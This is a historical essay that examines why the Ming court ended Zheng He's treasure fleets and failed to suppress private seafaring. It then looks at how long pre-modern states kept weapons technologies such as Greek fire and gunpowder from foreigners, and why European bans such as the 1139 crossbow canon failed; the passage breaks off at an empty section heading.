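The Yongle emperor (reigned 1402–1424) put the treasure fleets under Zheng He, a palace eunuch. In 1421 lightning burnt down three halls of his new palace in Beijing. He took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They attacked the voyages, and he stopped sending the fleets. He also jailed some of the critics, and early in 1424 he ordered Zheng He abroad again. Wade (2004) points out in *Zheng He Voyages* that the usual count of seven voyages omits this mission.

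Yongle died that summer. His son, who owed the throne to the officials, cancelled the voyages in his first decree but died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, revived them in 1430, just after the death of Xia Yuanji, the finance minister who had opposed them for years. The last fleet sailed in early 1431 and had returned by 1433.

The Xuande emperor died in 1435 and left an eight-year-old heir, Zhengtong. The officials who governed for the boy abolished the post of commandant of seagoing vessels, dismissed its troops and cancelled most official orders for silk, porcelain and ironware. They also had seagoing ships broken up or rebuilt as "fast boats" that could not sail the deep sea. Siu treats this as the dismantling of the whole navy, but concedes in a footnote that the chronicle records the order only for one coastal province, Zhejiang.

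Siu lists no law from around 1436 that banned building seagoing ships, although the popular version says such a ban was in place by then. Private shipbuilding had already been illegal since 1371, and in 1437 the court relaxed its rules a little by letting people in South Zhili, the region north of Zhejiang, fish at sea.

The evidence that officials destroyed the records of the voyages is weaker. The Chenghua emperor (reigned 1465–1487) asked about the voyages, and senior officials supposedly got rid of the files to discourage him. Siu repeats this as fact. But the best-known account, which names Liu Daxia, dates from 1574, about a century later. In a similar story in the official history of the Ming, Liu hid files on a war in Vietnam, so somebody may have confused the two. Some documents certainly survived, because Zheng He's secretary copied three imperial edicts into a travel book.

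### One decision for a whole empire

Diamond centres his argument about how societies lose technologies on the Ming voyages. He says all societies go through fads in which they drop something useful. Britain, he says, rejected electric lighting until the 1920s. Usually, either a neighbour that avoided the mistake outcompetes the society, or the society copies that neighbour. Diamond argues that a united China had no such neighbour, so it permanently lost its shipbuilding tradition "because of the decision by one person." He compares the empire to Tasmania, where a few thousand isolated people stopped making bone tools. In Europe, by contrast, Columbus could take his plan from one court to the next.

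This argument holds only if a single decision applied everywhere and the craft of building ocean-going ships then died out because nobody nearby had kept practicing it.

The first claim is only partly right. The court stopped the voyages three times between 1421 and 1435 and restarted them twice, and a group of officials made the final decision in the name of the child emperor Zhengtong. Most of the emperors wanted the voyages to continue. In 1439 Zhengtong, still young, ordered a new seagoing ship for a mission to Bengal. He later sent missions to Sumatra and to Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and in 1446 he planned to punish a high official for delivering a ship late. After the Mongols captured him in battle in 1449, the officials restricted overseas contact again.

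Unity still mattered, because there was no second Chinese government to continue the fleets. But Diamond, who blames central rule for ending the fleets, doesn't credit it with making them possible. Yongle's chronicle contains orders for at least 2,868 ships between 1403 and 1419, and only a ruler who could tax the whole country could have paid for them.

### Why officials wanted the fleets gone

The usual explanation for the end of the voyages is their cost. The Yongle emperor was also paying to build a capital, rebuild the Grand Canal, fight the Mongols and occupy northern Vietnam. In 1421 his officials complained that missions from abroad "drained the Middle Kingdom."

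Siu agrees that the treasury was in trouble but doubts that the voyages lost money. He estimates that the court resold pepper in China at eight to twenty times what it had paid. But the ministries had to finance the fleets while eunuchs kept the proceeds in storehouses that only the emperor could open, so even a profitable voyage was a loss to the officials. Once the officials controlled the boy emperor, they audited the eunuchs and took over the treasuries. In 1436 they gave the emperor a fixed income in silver, worth 15 per cent of the empire's grain tax.

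This explanation fits the timing well, since the voyages resumed under emperors who dominated their officials and stopped under emperors who depended on them. It doesn't prove that the voyages paid for themselves, because a gross profit on pepper leaves out the cost of the ships, the crews and the gifts to foreign kings.

The northern frontier is a less convincing cause of the final stop. Yongle had spent two decades as a commander there, and he moved the capital to Beijing to be closer to the Mongol threat. But the move was complete by 1421, and the court sent out another great fleet ten years later. The disaster of 1449 came too late to have ended the voyages, though it helps explain why nobody revived them. Eloranta (2016), in a review of Philip Hoffman's work, notes that defence against nomads left less money for navies.

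After 1435 the court stopped shipping tax grain to Beijing by sea, sent it all by the Grand Canal, and moved the marines to river transport. The government therefore lost its most routine reason to keep seagoing ships.

None of these causes involved an objection to ships as a technology. Historians have compared the end of the voyages to the end of the American Moon landings, when a government dropped an expensive programme without forbidding anyone to build rockets. The comparison fits the state's fleet, but the Ming did forbid private individuals to build ships.

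### The ban on private trade

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the dynasty, faced coastal raids by Japanese pirates, who were joined by followers of the warlords he had defeated. Under the prohibitions he introduced in 1371, anyone who built an ocean-going junk or traded abroad without permission risked death, and their family risked banishment. In 1374, according to Wade, he closed the three offices that supervised maritime trade. After that, foreign trade was legal only through official missions.

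The Mongol dynasty that ruled China before the Ming had already banned private seafaring in 1314 and sent only official ships, as *The Official Capital Ship of Yuan Dynasty and Yang Shu* describes. Under Yongle, the Ming ban also protected the court's share of the trade. Private shipbuilding was a capital crime while government yards were building hundreds of ships. At that stage the policy was closer to a state monopoly than to an attack on the technology.

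People often broke the ban. In an order of July 1433, Xuande complained that officials, soldiers and civilians had "frequently built ocean-going ships" and gone abroad pretending to be on court business. He offered informers half of an offender's property, presumably because he could not rely on the men meant to enforce the ban. Most of the smuggling cases the court punished before 1530 involved local officials or military officers. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean shipwrecked on the coast in the later fifteenth century, found merchants openly selling foreign goods.

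Historians disagree about why smuggling grew. Lin Renchuan blames the strictness of the ban, while Siu argues that private merchants were filling the gap left by the state's fleets, citing the gangs of smugglers that the court began uncovering in the 1430s. Xuande's order poses a problem for Siu's argument, since it shows that people were already often building ships in the summer the last treasure fleet came home. The number of smugglers caught also depends on how hard officials were looking. On either view, private seafaring grew while the state's shrank, which we would not expect if one decision had ended Chinese ocean-going shipping.

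### Pirates and licences

In late 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged Guangzhou for months with more than three hundred seagoing ships. The court renewed its bans that year and again in 1459 and 1460. *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* mentions an edict against private shipbuilding from the same period, which is probably one of these bans. Popular histories also cite a rule of 1500 that made it a capital crime to build a ship with more than two masts. They seldom quote its wording, so it is hard to tell whether it covered every large ship or only those built for illegal trade.

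Meanwhile, officials on the coast were making exceptions. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian in 1452 and in Zhejiang in 1472, which helped conceal longer voyages. Around 1500 Guangdong began to let foreign merchants in. In an entry for 1517, translated by Wade, court chroniclers blamed one provincial official for persuading the government to receive all foreign ships. The Portuguese came too, and the government then had to spend heavily every year on warships and guns. In 1525 it closed the coast to keep its own merchants at home. It was still willing to learn from foreign shipping, and that year it let the Nanjing garrison build an oared warship with six Portuguese-style guns.

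The most serious attempt to enforce the ban began in July 1547. That month, according to the *Biography of Zhu Wan* (2022), the court put Zhu in charge of coastal defence in both Zhejiang and Fujian. He attacked the smugglers' bases and was making progress when the court dismissed him for killing people without authority. Powerful coastal families lived on the trade and had good reason to want him removed. Raids then grew much worse and peaked in 1555. The Chinese called the raiders *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, but most of them were Chinese, and many had lost their livelihoods because of the ban.

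The court legalised private overseas trade in 1567, and piracy subsided at about the same time. Legal trade may explain only part of the decline, because Ming armies had also spent more than a decade fighting the pirates.

The legalisation was partial. Merchants in Fujian had to sail from a single port, Yuegang, and trade with Japan remained illegal. The original plan licensed 50 ships. In 1589, as Wade translates the record, Fujian's governor reported that nobody could keep to the original limits. The Ministry of War proposed 44 ships for each of two trading zones, or 88 in all. The governor also wanted merchants to apply before they built a ship and to name the country it would visit, so that officials could refuse permission if the quota was full. The government now accepted large ships if it could count them, and it had a reason to want them because it taxed each ship by its width.

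### Which skills disappeared

Diamond's second claim, that the craft of shipbuilding died out, is mostly wrong. Ordinary Chinese trading junks were 20 to 30 metres long before 1500 and normally 30 metres afterwards, so private ships grew somewhat after the treasure fleets had gone. Large-scale piracy also required skilled shipbuilders. Wade reports that in 1589 government troops in Guangdong fought more than a hundred double-masted ships that had been raiding the state's pearl beds, and captured 1,121 men.

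Government yards kept some of their skill too. They built a seagoing ship for envoys from Java in 1447, eleven years after such work had supposedly ended. In the sixteenth century, navy ships usually beat pirate ships in open water.

China did lose the ability to build and supply a treasure fleet. Historians argue about the size of Zheng He's largest ships, but even a cautious estimate of about 50 metres makes them much longer than a merchant's junk. Chinese sailors also stopped going to Arabia and East Africa, so practical knowledge of those routes would have faded within a generation or two. Private merchants needed neither the ships nor the routes, because they could make good money on shorter trips to Japan and Southeast Asia, and a ship designed to impress foreign kings would have been a poor investment. These skills disappeared because the state, their only customer, stopped paying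 for them. The ban on private building probably made little difference.

### What the court could and could not stop

By the definitions used here, the Ming state renounced its treasure fleet and tried to suppress private seafaring, but Chinese society never renounced ocean-going ships. Both policies were made under central rule, so central rule cannot explain why the state succeeded in ending the fleet but failed to suppress private seafaring.

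Funding better explains why the court could end the fleet more easily than private voyages. The treasury paid for the fleet's ships, crews and cargo, so officials in the capital could end it by withdrawing the money and abolishing the posts, without anyone's cooperation on the coast. A private junk had its own investors and buyers abroad, and could set out from any of hundreds of inlets. To stop it, the court needed local officers to act against their neighbours and often against their own income. Diamond's argument holds for a programme that a government funds itself, but an order that legally binds everyone may still go unenforced a few hundred miles from the palace.

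Even within the state, the restraint had to be actively maintained. The Zhengtong Emperor, still a boy, was ordering seagoing ships again four years after his officials had scrapped the fleet.

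## How long states kept weapons technology from foreigners

The Ming court tried to stop its own subjects from building seagoing ships, but many other pre-modern rulers kept making weapons themselves and wanted only to stop foreigners from getting them. Their export bans kept knowledge from spreading for between a few years and about five centuries.

A ruler could withhold finished arms, the materials for making them, or the skill to make and use them. A smuggled sword arms one man until it breaks, and a load of iron is useful only to people who have smiths. A shipwright who changes sides can train others, who can then supply their new state without smuggling.

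| Date | Who made the rule | What foreigners could not have | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | Honorius and Theodosius II, Roman emperors | Lessons in shipbuilding | Know-how | Death |
| 450s | Marcian, eastern Roman emperor | Weapons, armour and unworked iron | Finished arms, raw materials | Death and loss of all property |
| 805 | Charlemagne | Weapons and breastplates | Finished arms | Loss of all the merchant's goods |
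| About 950 | Constantine VII, Byzantine emperor | Greek fire | Finished arms, know-how | Loss of office, a curse, and death at the hands of any zealous Christian |
| 1076 | Song dynasty, China | Saltpetre and sulphur | Raw materials | Punishment under a border-trade law that also rewarded informers |
| 1179 | Third Lateran Council | Weapons, timber for galleys, service as captains and pilots | All three | Excommunication, confiscation, and slavery if captured |

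### Roman iron and Roman shipwrights

Roman law had long treated supplying an enemy with arms, horses or money as treason. In the fourth century the emperors also began to restrict trade with foreigners in general. Valentinian I (reigned 364–375) banned taking wine, oil and other liquids to the barbarians, even as samples. The legal historian Costa calls this the most comprehensive ban on trade with barbarians in the surviving laws of the period. The ban did not mention weapons, so not every Roman export ban was meant to protect a military advantage.

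Marcian forbade anyone to sell cuirasses, shields, bows, arrows, swords or unworked iron to barbarians, including those who had come to Constantinople on an embassy. Historians disagree about how much difference such laws made, as Leraczyk (2019) explains in *Non enim crimen dicitur, quod mortis adegit impulsus*, a study of a related Roman law. Some scholars believe there was a general ban and a thriving black market, because archaeologists have found so many Roman weapons beyond the frontier. Boris Rankov thinks others have exaggerated both the trade and the official reaction to it.

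The finds cannot settle the question. Many of the Roman swords from Danish bogs date from the early third century, more than two hundred years before Marcian, and a sword could also cross the frontier as a gift, as plunder or with a soldier going home. The peoples beyond the frontier also had their own smiths. The ban could limit how many good weapons they had, but there was no secret for it to protect, so there was no moment when a Roman advantage ended.

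The late Roman state also controlled the people who made its arms. *The Fabricae* (James, 2023), a study of the state's arms factories, quotes a law of Theodosius II that bound armourers and their children to the trade until they died. James warns that the law's dramatic language does not fully describe how the factories worked. Under an earlier law, of 398, officials branded armourers on the arm so that they could recognise runaways. The emperors probably wanted above all to keep the factories staffed, but tying armourers to their workshops also made it harder for them to take their skills abroad.

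Justinian's sixth-century law *Concerning Arms* (translated 1932) made weapons a state monopoly. He wanted to stop his subjects from fighting private wars, but the monopoly also left foreigners fewer sellers to approach.

The shipbuilding law of 419 was a response to a leak of knowledge. According to the fuller version in the Theodosian Code, some people had taught barbarians to build ships, and the bishop of Chersonesus, in the Crimea, had pleaded on the offenders' behalf. The emperors released them but set the death penalty for anyone who did so in future. A law of the following year, which García Fueyo (2021) examines in *Notas relativas a las limitaciones introducidas al comercio exterior por vía marítima*, aimed to stop illicit goods from reaching barbarians by sea. Shipmasters had to declare their destination to a local official and keep a copy of the declaration.

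Roman naval superiority in the western Mediterranean lasted only another twenty years. The Vandals took Carthage and its harbour in 439, and in 455 their fleet carried the army that sacked Rome. Capturing a major port had given them ships, shipyards and sailors without anyone having to break the law of 419.

### Frankish swords and timber for Egypt

Charlemagne's rule of 805 was narrower than the Roman ones. *Limits on Passage of Merchants*, a translation that Fordham University put online in 1998, lists nine places on his eastern frontier, from Bardowick in the north to Lorch on the Danube, as the limits for merchants trading with the Slavs and Avars. It also names the officials in charge of them. Charlemagne forbade the merchants to bring arms or breastplates to sell. If an official caught a merchant with any, the palace took half of all his goods, and the royal inspectors and the finder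 divided the rest, which gave men far from court a reason to search merchants' baggage.

The translations differ on whom the rule covered. In Fordham's version, the merchants "come from" the lands of the Slavs and Avars. *Emporial Embargoes*, an article on the same text, uses a translation closer to the Latin, in which they "travel to" those lands. Charlemagne was therefore mainly restraining merchants who set out from his own territory.

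Despite the ban, Frankish swords spread across Scandinavia and eastern Europe, where archaeologists have found many inlaid with the maker's name Ulfberht, along with local imitations that misspell it. In 864, 59 years after Charlemagne's ban, his grandson Charles the Bald made it a capital crime to give the Vikings weapons, mail coats or horses, even as ransom. The heavier penalty suggests that the threat of losing one's goods had not been enough to stop the trade.

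The Third Lateran Council, a gathering of the Western Church, tried to stop Christians from arming the Muslim states of the eastern Mediterranean, but it had to rely on others to enforce the ban. According to the English text of Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Concilium Lateranum III*, the council excommunicated anyone who supplied the "Saracens" with arms, told Catholic princes to confiscate offenders' possessions, and allowed whoever captured the offenders to keep them as slaves. Churches in port cities were to repeat the excommunication often and solemnly. The council also condemned Christians who served as captains or pilots on Saracen ships, which shows that Christians were selling their skills as well as goods.

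In this translation, the traders sell "wood for helmets". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Latin word can also mean "galley". Leclercq's *Third Lateran Council (1179)* summarises the canon as a ban on material for building galleys, which makes much more sense because Egypt had very little timber fit for ships.

In a letter to the caliph in Baghdad in about 1175, Egypt's ruler Saladin had already boasted that the Venetians, Pisans and Genoese all brought him the weapons that his men used against Christians. He had reason to exaggerate, but the Church evidently believed something similar. In 1215 another council repeated the ban and extended it to iron, complete ships and advice about war machines. The merchants of the Italian ports made their living from this trade, and the officials who were supposed to confiscate their goods often came from the same families. It is hard to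 find any period in which the embargo cut off Egypt's supply.

### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine crews sprayed at enemy ships through a bronze tube, and it kept burning on the water. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates its use at sea from about 673, when it destroyed an Arab fleet blockading Constantinople, to at least the 1180s. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that it was a petroleum weapon unrelated to gunpowder.

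The main evidence of an official rule is Constantine VII Porphyrogenitus's *De administrando Imperio* (translated 1985), a handbook he wrote for his son around 950. The emperor complains that foreigners had often asked for Greek fire, and gives his son a speech for refusing them. The son was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, with orders that Christians should make it only in their capital and never send it or teach it to another nation. Curses on the altar of Hagia Sophia threatened anyone who disobeyed, whether emperor, patriarch or commoner.

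Constantine VII introduces this speech as one of several "clever excuses", and in the one before it, an angel delivers the imperial robes. Constantine the Great died in 337, more than three centuries before the first known use of Greek fire. The handbook is therefore good evidence that emperors refused to share the weapon, but weak evidence that anyone carved those penalties on an altar.

It also includes an account of a leak, in which foreigners bribed a military governor to hand over some of the fire. In the story, flames from heaven killed him as he was about to enter a church. The flames are legend, but the bribe is believable, because an emperor who wanted foreigners to stop asking for the fire had little reason to invent a successful bribe.

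Enemies also captured Greek fire in war. Between 812 and 814 the Bulgars took two Byzantine towns and found 36 of the tubes used to spray it, along with some of the liquid. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire*, they could not work out how to use them. In 827 the Arabs captured at least one fireship intact, but they kept throwing burning petroleum in pots and from catapults, and apparently never copied the Byzantine way of spraying it.

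Greek fire required equipment as well as the liquid itself. A Viking saga that Charles cites describes men heating the liquid over a furnace before it roared out of a brass tube. Charles adds that the crew must also have needed a pump to pressurise the liquid, a valve to release it and a flame to light it, and had to use them on a wooden ship without burning themselves. Many historians think the emperors divided the knowledge, so that the people who prepared the fuel, built the pumps and worked the tubes each knew only their own job. They infer this mostly from the failures of Byzantium's enemies, since no surviving Byzantine text explains how the work was organised.

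The Bulgars are a weaker test of this explanation than they seem, because they had no real navy and little reason to persist with a naval weapon. The Arabs are a better test, because they had warships, petroleum and several centuries in which to experiment. Their firepots may have served them well enough, but a weapon that had destroyed their fleets was surely worth copying if they could.

Byzantium seems to have kept its advantage in Greek fire over its immediate rivals for about five hundred years, although others could rediscover the secret. A Chinese military manual of 1044 describes a petroleum flamethrower with a brass tank and a piston pump, and nobody knows whether the idea came from the west or the Chinese developed it independently. Haldon later built a full-size version of the Byzantine weapon that burned Crimean oil and threw flames 10 to 15 metres.

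### Gunpowder

The same Chinese manual contains three formulas for gunpowder, a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. The Song dynasty, which ruled most of China from 960 and the south until 1279, had strong reasons to keep gunpowder secret because it faced powerful cavalry states to the north. Government workshops in the capital, Kaifeng, included a department for gunpowder and another for petroleum weapons. Workers had to memorize the procedures and could not pass them on.

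In 1076 the Song banned private trade in saltpetre and sulphur on the northern frontier. Some modern accounts date a first ban to 1067. The government could not control the world's supply of sulphur, because it imported much of its own. In 1084 it tried to buy 500,000 catties, roughly 300 tonnes, from Japan.

The largest known leak came through conquest. In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who had founded the Jin dynasty, took Kaifeng, which had the workshops and many of the craftsmen. By 1221 Jin armies were throwing iron-cased bombs into a Song city, and in 1232 they used bombs and fire-spurting lances to defend Kaifeng against the Mongols. The Song therefore kept their lead over their nearest rival for perhaps only 51 years, and at most 145, after the ban of 1076.

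Knowledge of gunpowder reached the far end of Eurasia soon afterwards. In 1267 the English friar Roger Bacon described firecrackers used as children's toys. Around 1280 the Syrian writer Hasan al-Rammah explained how to purify saltpetre, and in 1326 Florence was ordering cannon. Historians have not traced this spread to a single theft or traitor. The Mongol conquests moved soldiers, engineers and merchants across the continent, and the recipe was short enough that any of them could have carried it.

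A Latin collection of 35 recipes, which circulated by about 1300 under the name of Marcus Graecus, covers both gunpowder and Greek fire. Readers could make gunpowder by following its recipe, even if the results were poor at first, but the recipe for Greek fire gave them only a fiercely burning substance, without the pump, tube and crew needed to project it.

| | Greek fire | Gunpowder |
|---|---|---|
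| What a maker needed | The right crude oil, a furnace, a pump, a valve and a tube | Saltpetre, sulphur, charcoal and something to grind them in |
| Hardest step | Heating and spraying the fuel safely from a ship | Purifying the saltpetre |
| Who made it | A few specialists working for the emperor | State workshops, and later private firework makers too |
| Use of a captured supply | Very little without trained operators | Immediate, and a clue to the ingredients |
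| Time before a close rival had it | About 500 years without a clear copy | 51 to 145 years after the ban of 1076 |

Gunpowder was harder to use well than to make, because good cannon required skilled founders and gunners needed practice. But an army could start with crude bombs and fire arrows and improve them in the field, whereas a Greek fire apparatus that only half worked mainly endangered its own crew.

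### How Korea learned to make gunpowder

Korea's case is unusual because the records describe the transfer itself. Koreans had seen powder weapons and had tested one by 1356, but they could not make enough powder themselves. In the 1370s they badly wanted it to fight Japanese pirates, and asked the new Ming government for help. According to the *History of Goryeo*, the chronicle of the dynasty that then ruled Korea, the Hongwu emperor told them in 1374 to collect 500,000 catties of saltpetre and 100,000 of sulphur and send them to China, where his own people would mix the powder and send it back. He was willing to supply the powder but apparently not to teach the Koreans how to make it.

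A Korean official named Ch'oe Mu-sŏn got around this within about three years. In one account, he questioned every merchant who arrived from southern China until he found one who knew the method, then housed and fed him for weeks while learning it. In another, Ch'oe had his servants learn the craft from a neighbour, a Chinese saltpetre maker named Yi Wŏn. In both accounts, Ch'oe secured the teacher's help through hospitality. Neither mentions a punishment for the teacher, who was by then out of the Ming government's reach.

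In 1377 the Korean court took Ch'oe's advice and set up an office to make gunpowder and guns. Three years later Korean ships used these weapons to burn a pirate fleet of several hundred vessels at the mouth of the Kŭm River. China's lead over Korea had lasted about three centuries from the Song ban, but the Koreans do not seem to have tried very hard to end it for most of that time, and they needed only one informant once they had an urgent reason.

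### Keeping a secret and losing it

The number of people who know a secret strongly affects how long it lasts. Suppose that each of them has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving it away in any year, independently of the others. If *k* people know it, the chance that it survives *t* years is 0.999^(*kt*). Ten people then have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a century, which is the same chance that a thousand people have of keeping it for a year. If each of the ten knows only one part, the secret is safer still, because several of them must defect to the same buyer.

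However, a plague, a purge or a few years without wages could end a craft that only ten people practised, and Byzantium did lose Greek fire. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople by sea in 1203, its fleet was an ideal target, but no account mentions the weapon. The defenders sent improvised fireships instead. Charles writes that the recipe was lost when the empire fell in 1453, but the weapon's absence from accounts of the 1203 attack suggests that the Byzantines already had no working apparatus by then.

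Charles suggests that the Byzantines lost Greek fire either because they forgot how to propel the flame or because they lost control of the region that supplied the oil. The emperors had also let their navy decay in the two decades before the crusade. If the oil ran out, secrecy did not cause the loss. But secrecy would have made any interruption much harder to repair, because the Byzantines had no private makers to hire, foreign fleets to copy or published manuals to consult. By contrast, a kingdom that forgot how to make gunpowder in 1400 could have relearned it from almost any of its neighbours.

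### The silkworm eggs

The secret of making silk, a civilian technology, lasted far longer than that of either weapon. Chinese farmers had been rearing silkworms for some three thousand years when, in about 552, a party of monks told the emperor Justinian that they could bring him the eggs. The contemporary historian Procopius says that they went back east, returned with the eggs and hatched them in Byzantine territory. A slightly later writer instead credits a Persian who hid the eggs in a hollow cane.

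Justinian had good reason to want them, since most of his silk came through Persia, his chief enemy. Edward Gibbon's history (online at CCEL) reports a third-century emperor's complaint that a pound of silk cost twelve ounces of gold, a full Roman pound. Gibbon also says that Justinian's subjects used the great majority of the silk that China exported.

There is little evidence that China punished the export of silkworms with death, as popular histories often claim. The best-known ancient story of a ban is a legend that the Chinese monk Xuanzang heard in the seventh century. In it, a princess who married the king of Khotan, in Central Asia, smuggled silkworm eggs past the border guards in her headdress. Distance and foreigners' ignorance probably protected the secret better than border guards did. Educated Romans had believed that silk was combed from the leaves of trees, so they would not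 have known what to steal.

Because silkworms breed, the monks needed only a small batch of eggs and some knowledge of how to feed the caterpillars to start silk production. The Bulgars had 36 tubes and a supply of fuel for Greek fire but could not use them.

### What made secrecy last

Harsh penalties do not explain which secrets lasted. Marcian threatened arms dealers with death and the Lateran council threatened them with slavery, but the trade was profitable and hard to detect. Greek fire was the best-kept secret, yet the penalty for revealing it may have existed only in a speech to foreigners.

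How long a state kept a weapon from foreigners depended largely on whether the makers had other buyers. The Byzantine emperor was the only buyer of Greek fire and employed the people who made it, so an outsider who wanted the secret had to corrupt one of a few men. A Frankish sword merchant or a Venetian timber dealer already had foreign customers, so obeying an export ban meant losing part of his income. The Ming court likewise found its own fleet much easier to stop than private junks.

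Controlling materials helped only where they were scarce. The right kind of petroleum came from a few places around the Black Sea that Byzantium could reach. Saltpetre forms in the soil of stables and old houses, so a government could keep it from its neighbours only until they learned to extract it.

Secrecy also worked best while only one state held the secret. After Ch'oe's success, Korea tried to keep the technology secret too. In the 1420s its government banned people in some coastal districts from making saltpetre, for fear that the Japanese would learn how, and in 1448 it treated a new manual on guns as confidential. This may well have slowed the Japanese down. But by then gunpowder had been in Europe for more than a century, and in 1543 the Japanese got matchlocks from Portuguese travellers, over whom Korea had no control.

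## Why bans failed where rulers competed

Korea could hide its gunpowder methods from the Japanese, but it could not stop Portuguese travellers from bringing matchlocks to Japan. In medieval and early modern Europe, every ban faced that problem from the start. A ruler who obeyed a ban might lose to a neighbour who did not. Craftsmen and inventors could take their skills to another court, and no king, emperor or pope could punish offenders everywhere. Writers usually illustrate these three reasons for failure with a few famous cases, some of which are weaker evidence than the retellings suggest.

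### What the crossbow canon forbade

The Second Lateran Council's 1139 canon against crossbowmen and archers was the most ambitious of the European bans because it tried to bind every ruler in Western Christendom. The suggestion that it covered only shooting contests for wagers goes back to H. J. Schroeder's comment in his 1937 translation, which the Medieval Sourcebook reprints.

The Danish historian Niels Lund later expanded this suggestion, describing a fairground entertainment in which a man bet an archer that the archer could not hit him from a certain distance. Jensen replied in *Løse skud i bøssen* that the Latin text mentions no fair, wager or contest. The precedent that Schroeder cited, a nearly identical canon of 1097 ascribed to Pope Urban II, does not mention any of these either. The medieval lawyers who discussed the ban also assumed that it concerned war. Jensen's argument is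 clearly stronger. Whether the rule was older than 1139 is less certain, because scholars disagree about whether Urban's council passed it or someone attributed it to him later to give it more authority.

In 1234 the canon entered the *Decretals*, the collection of Church law that Raymond of Peñafort compiled for Pope Gregory IX. Lawyers disagreed about whether it applied in a just war (Marek 2023, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*). A few read it literally and said it did, but most thought a just war made every means lawful. By 1298 John of Freiburg had written in a handbook for confessors that the ban covered only unjust wars, and that the anathema took effect only after a judge had pronounced it.

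A war counted as just if a lawful ruler fought it to recover a right or to repel an attack. Nearly every king could claim this about his own wars, so the exemption for just wars left very little of the ban in force.

### Kings who kept their crossbows

Christian rulers bought crossbows in large numbers over the next two centuries. David Bachrach's study of the English royal accounts, summarised in *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013), shows that King John set up at least six crossbow workshops. In 1211 his officials sent out four orders for bolts, totalling just under 200,000. When Henry III besieged a rebel's castle at Bedford in 1224, he told the sheriff of London to find five or six smiths to make bolts day and night. Edward I sent more than 564,000 bolts to his troops in Wales between 1282 and 1284. The garrison at Bedford, the Welsh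 and the Scots, whom Edward fought later, were all Christians.

Other rulers did the same. The cities of the Lombard League agreed in 1231 to raise 1,500 crossbowmen, and Philip IV of France ordered 2,000 crossbows in 1295 for a war in Aquitaine. In 1239 Pope Gregory IX, who had published the canon as Church law five years earlier, accepted an offer of forty knights and ten mounted crossbowmen from a count of Provence.

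Some writers believe that one ruler did obey. "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.", a 1961 article in the American magazine *The Nation*, claimed that Conrad III of Germany kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years and tried in vain to persuade other powers to follow. Thirteen years is just the time between the council and Conrad's death in 1152. A History Stack Exchange discussion of the canon quotes the article, but nobody there could trace the story to a medieval source. Like Perrin, the magazine was writing for readers worried about nuclear weapons.

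The evidence of a general lull is slightly better. William the Breton, a French chronicler, wrote that crossbows had been rare in France until Richard I of England popularised them from about 1185. But Richard died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and William had reason to exaggerate how new the weapon was if he wanted to show a king killed by something he had introduced. The canon also banned ordinary bows, which armies never gave up. The historian Matthew Strickland, also quoted in the discussion, concluded that commanders ignored the ban altogether because the weapons were so effective.

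Jensen compares the canon to a speed limit, which few drivers obey but which still slows traffic. That is possible, and nobody can measure how many bolts soldiers held back because of the canon, but the royal orders were so large that a large effect is hard to believe. France disbanded its crossbow units in 1527, nearly four centuries after the council, because guns had replaced them.

### The cost of holding back

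If every king had obeyed the canon, none would have been at a disadvantage. But the Church had no way to inspect armouries and offered no protection to a king who disarmed first. Many of the best crossbowmen were mercenaries from Genoa, Pisa and other Mediterranean ports, so a king who refused to hire them left them free to work for his enemy.

This explains why kings ignored the ban, but there is no well-documented case of a king who obeyed it and lost. Marek's account of archery in France and England is closer to a test. In 1384 Charles VI of France ordered his subjects to practise with the bow and crossbow in their free time. The order soon lapsed once the authorities realised how strong groups of trained commoners could become. In England, a statute of 1389 told servants and farm workers to give up football and dice and to practise archery on Sundays and feast days.

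In 1415 English archers helped to destroy a French army at Agincourt. Charles VII created a militia of 8,000 archers in 1448, returning to a policy the French crown had dropped 64 years earlier out of fear of its own people. This loosely fits the claim that rivals punish restraint. Mud and bad tactics also contributed to the defeat at Agincourt, and French kings had gone on hiring crossbowmen throughout. Restraint hurt France, but France still won the war in 1453, with the help of its artillery.

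### Inventors who could leave

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) argues in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* that one of the main reasons European rulers could not suppress new ideas was that original thinkers could cross borders so easily that no single ruler controlled them. He traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that small states favour learning by "stopping the progress of authority". Mokyr also measured how much a sample of creative people moved, and found that this varied between countries and over time. But people move for money and patronage as well as to escape bans, so a high rate of movement does not by itself show that movement defeated suppression.

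William Lee's knitting machine, the stocking frame, is a favourite example. In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, Lee went to France after Elizabeth I refused him a patent, failed there too, and came home to a second refusal from James I. *Theory is Tidy, History is Messy*, a review of their book on the website Merchants and Mechanics, points out that no document supports the story that the queen feared the machine would make beggars of her subjects. The story comes from old stocking knitters whose memories went back to the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years after the event, and Gravenor Henson wrote it down in 1831.

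Lee's documented career looks different. Historians commonly accept that Elizabeth encouraged him to adapt the frame to silk, which he managed by 1599. He stayed in business in London until 1608, when he signed a contract to make silk and worsted stockings in Rouen, and he died in France, perhaps in 1611. His brother James returned to England with seven operators and their frames. An apprentice who had never left was already using the machine to knit worsted.

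The trade then grew in England, the country that had supposedly rejected Lee's invention. London had 400 to 500 frames by 1644 and 1,400 by 1700, and all of England had 14,000 by 1750. Lee's move to Rouen shows that a skilled man could find a foreign backer, and his brother's return shows how easily machines and operators crossed the Channel. But there was no ban, and the invention did best in England, so the case is not evidence that moving abroad saved an invention from a ban.

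Moving a technique abroad was sometimes harder than Lee's story suggests. *The Violence Tournament*, Eltaher's summary of Philip Hoffman's work on European warfare, mentions a Swiss cannon founder who perfected a way of boring gun barrels in France. He had to import a whole team of workers to bring the technique to Spain. The founders had divided a difficult craft among several people, as the Byzantine crews who handled Greek fire had done, and a ruler could watch a team more easily than one man.

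### Columbus and the courts

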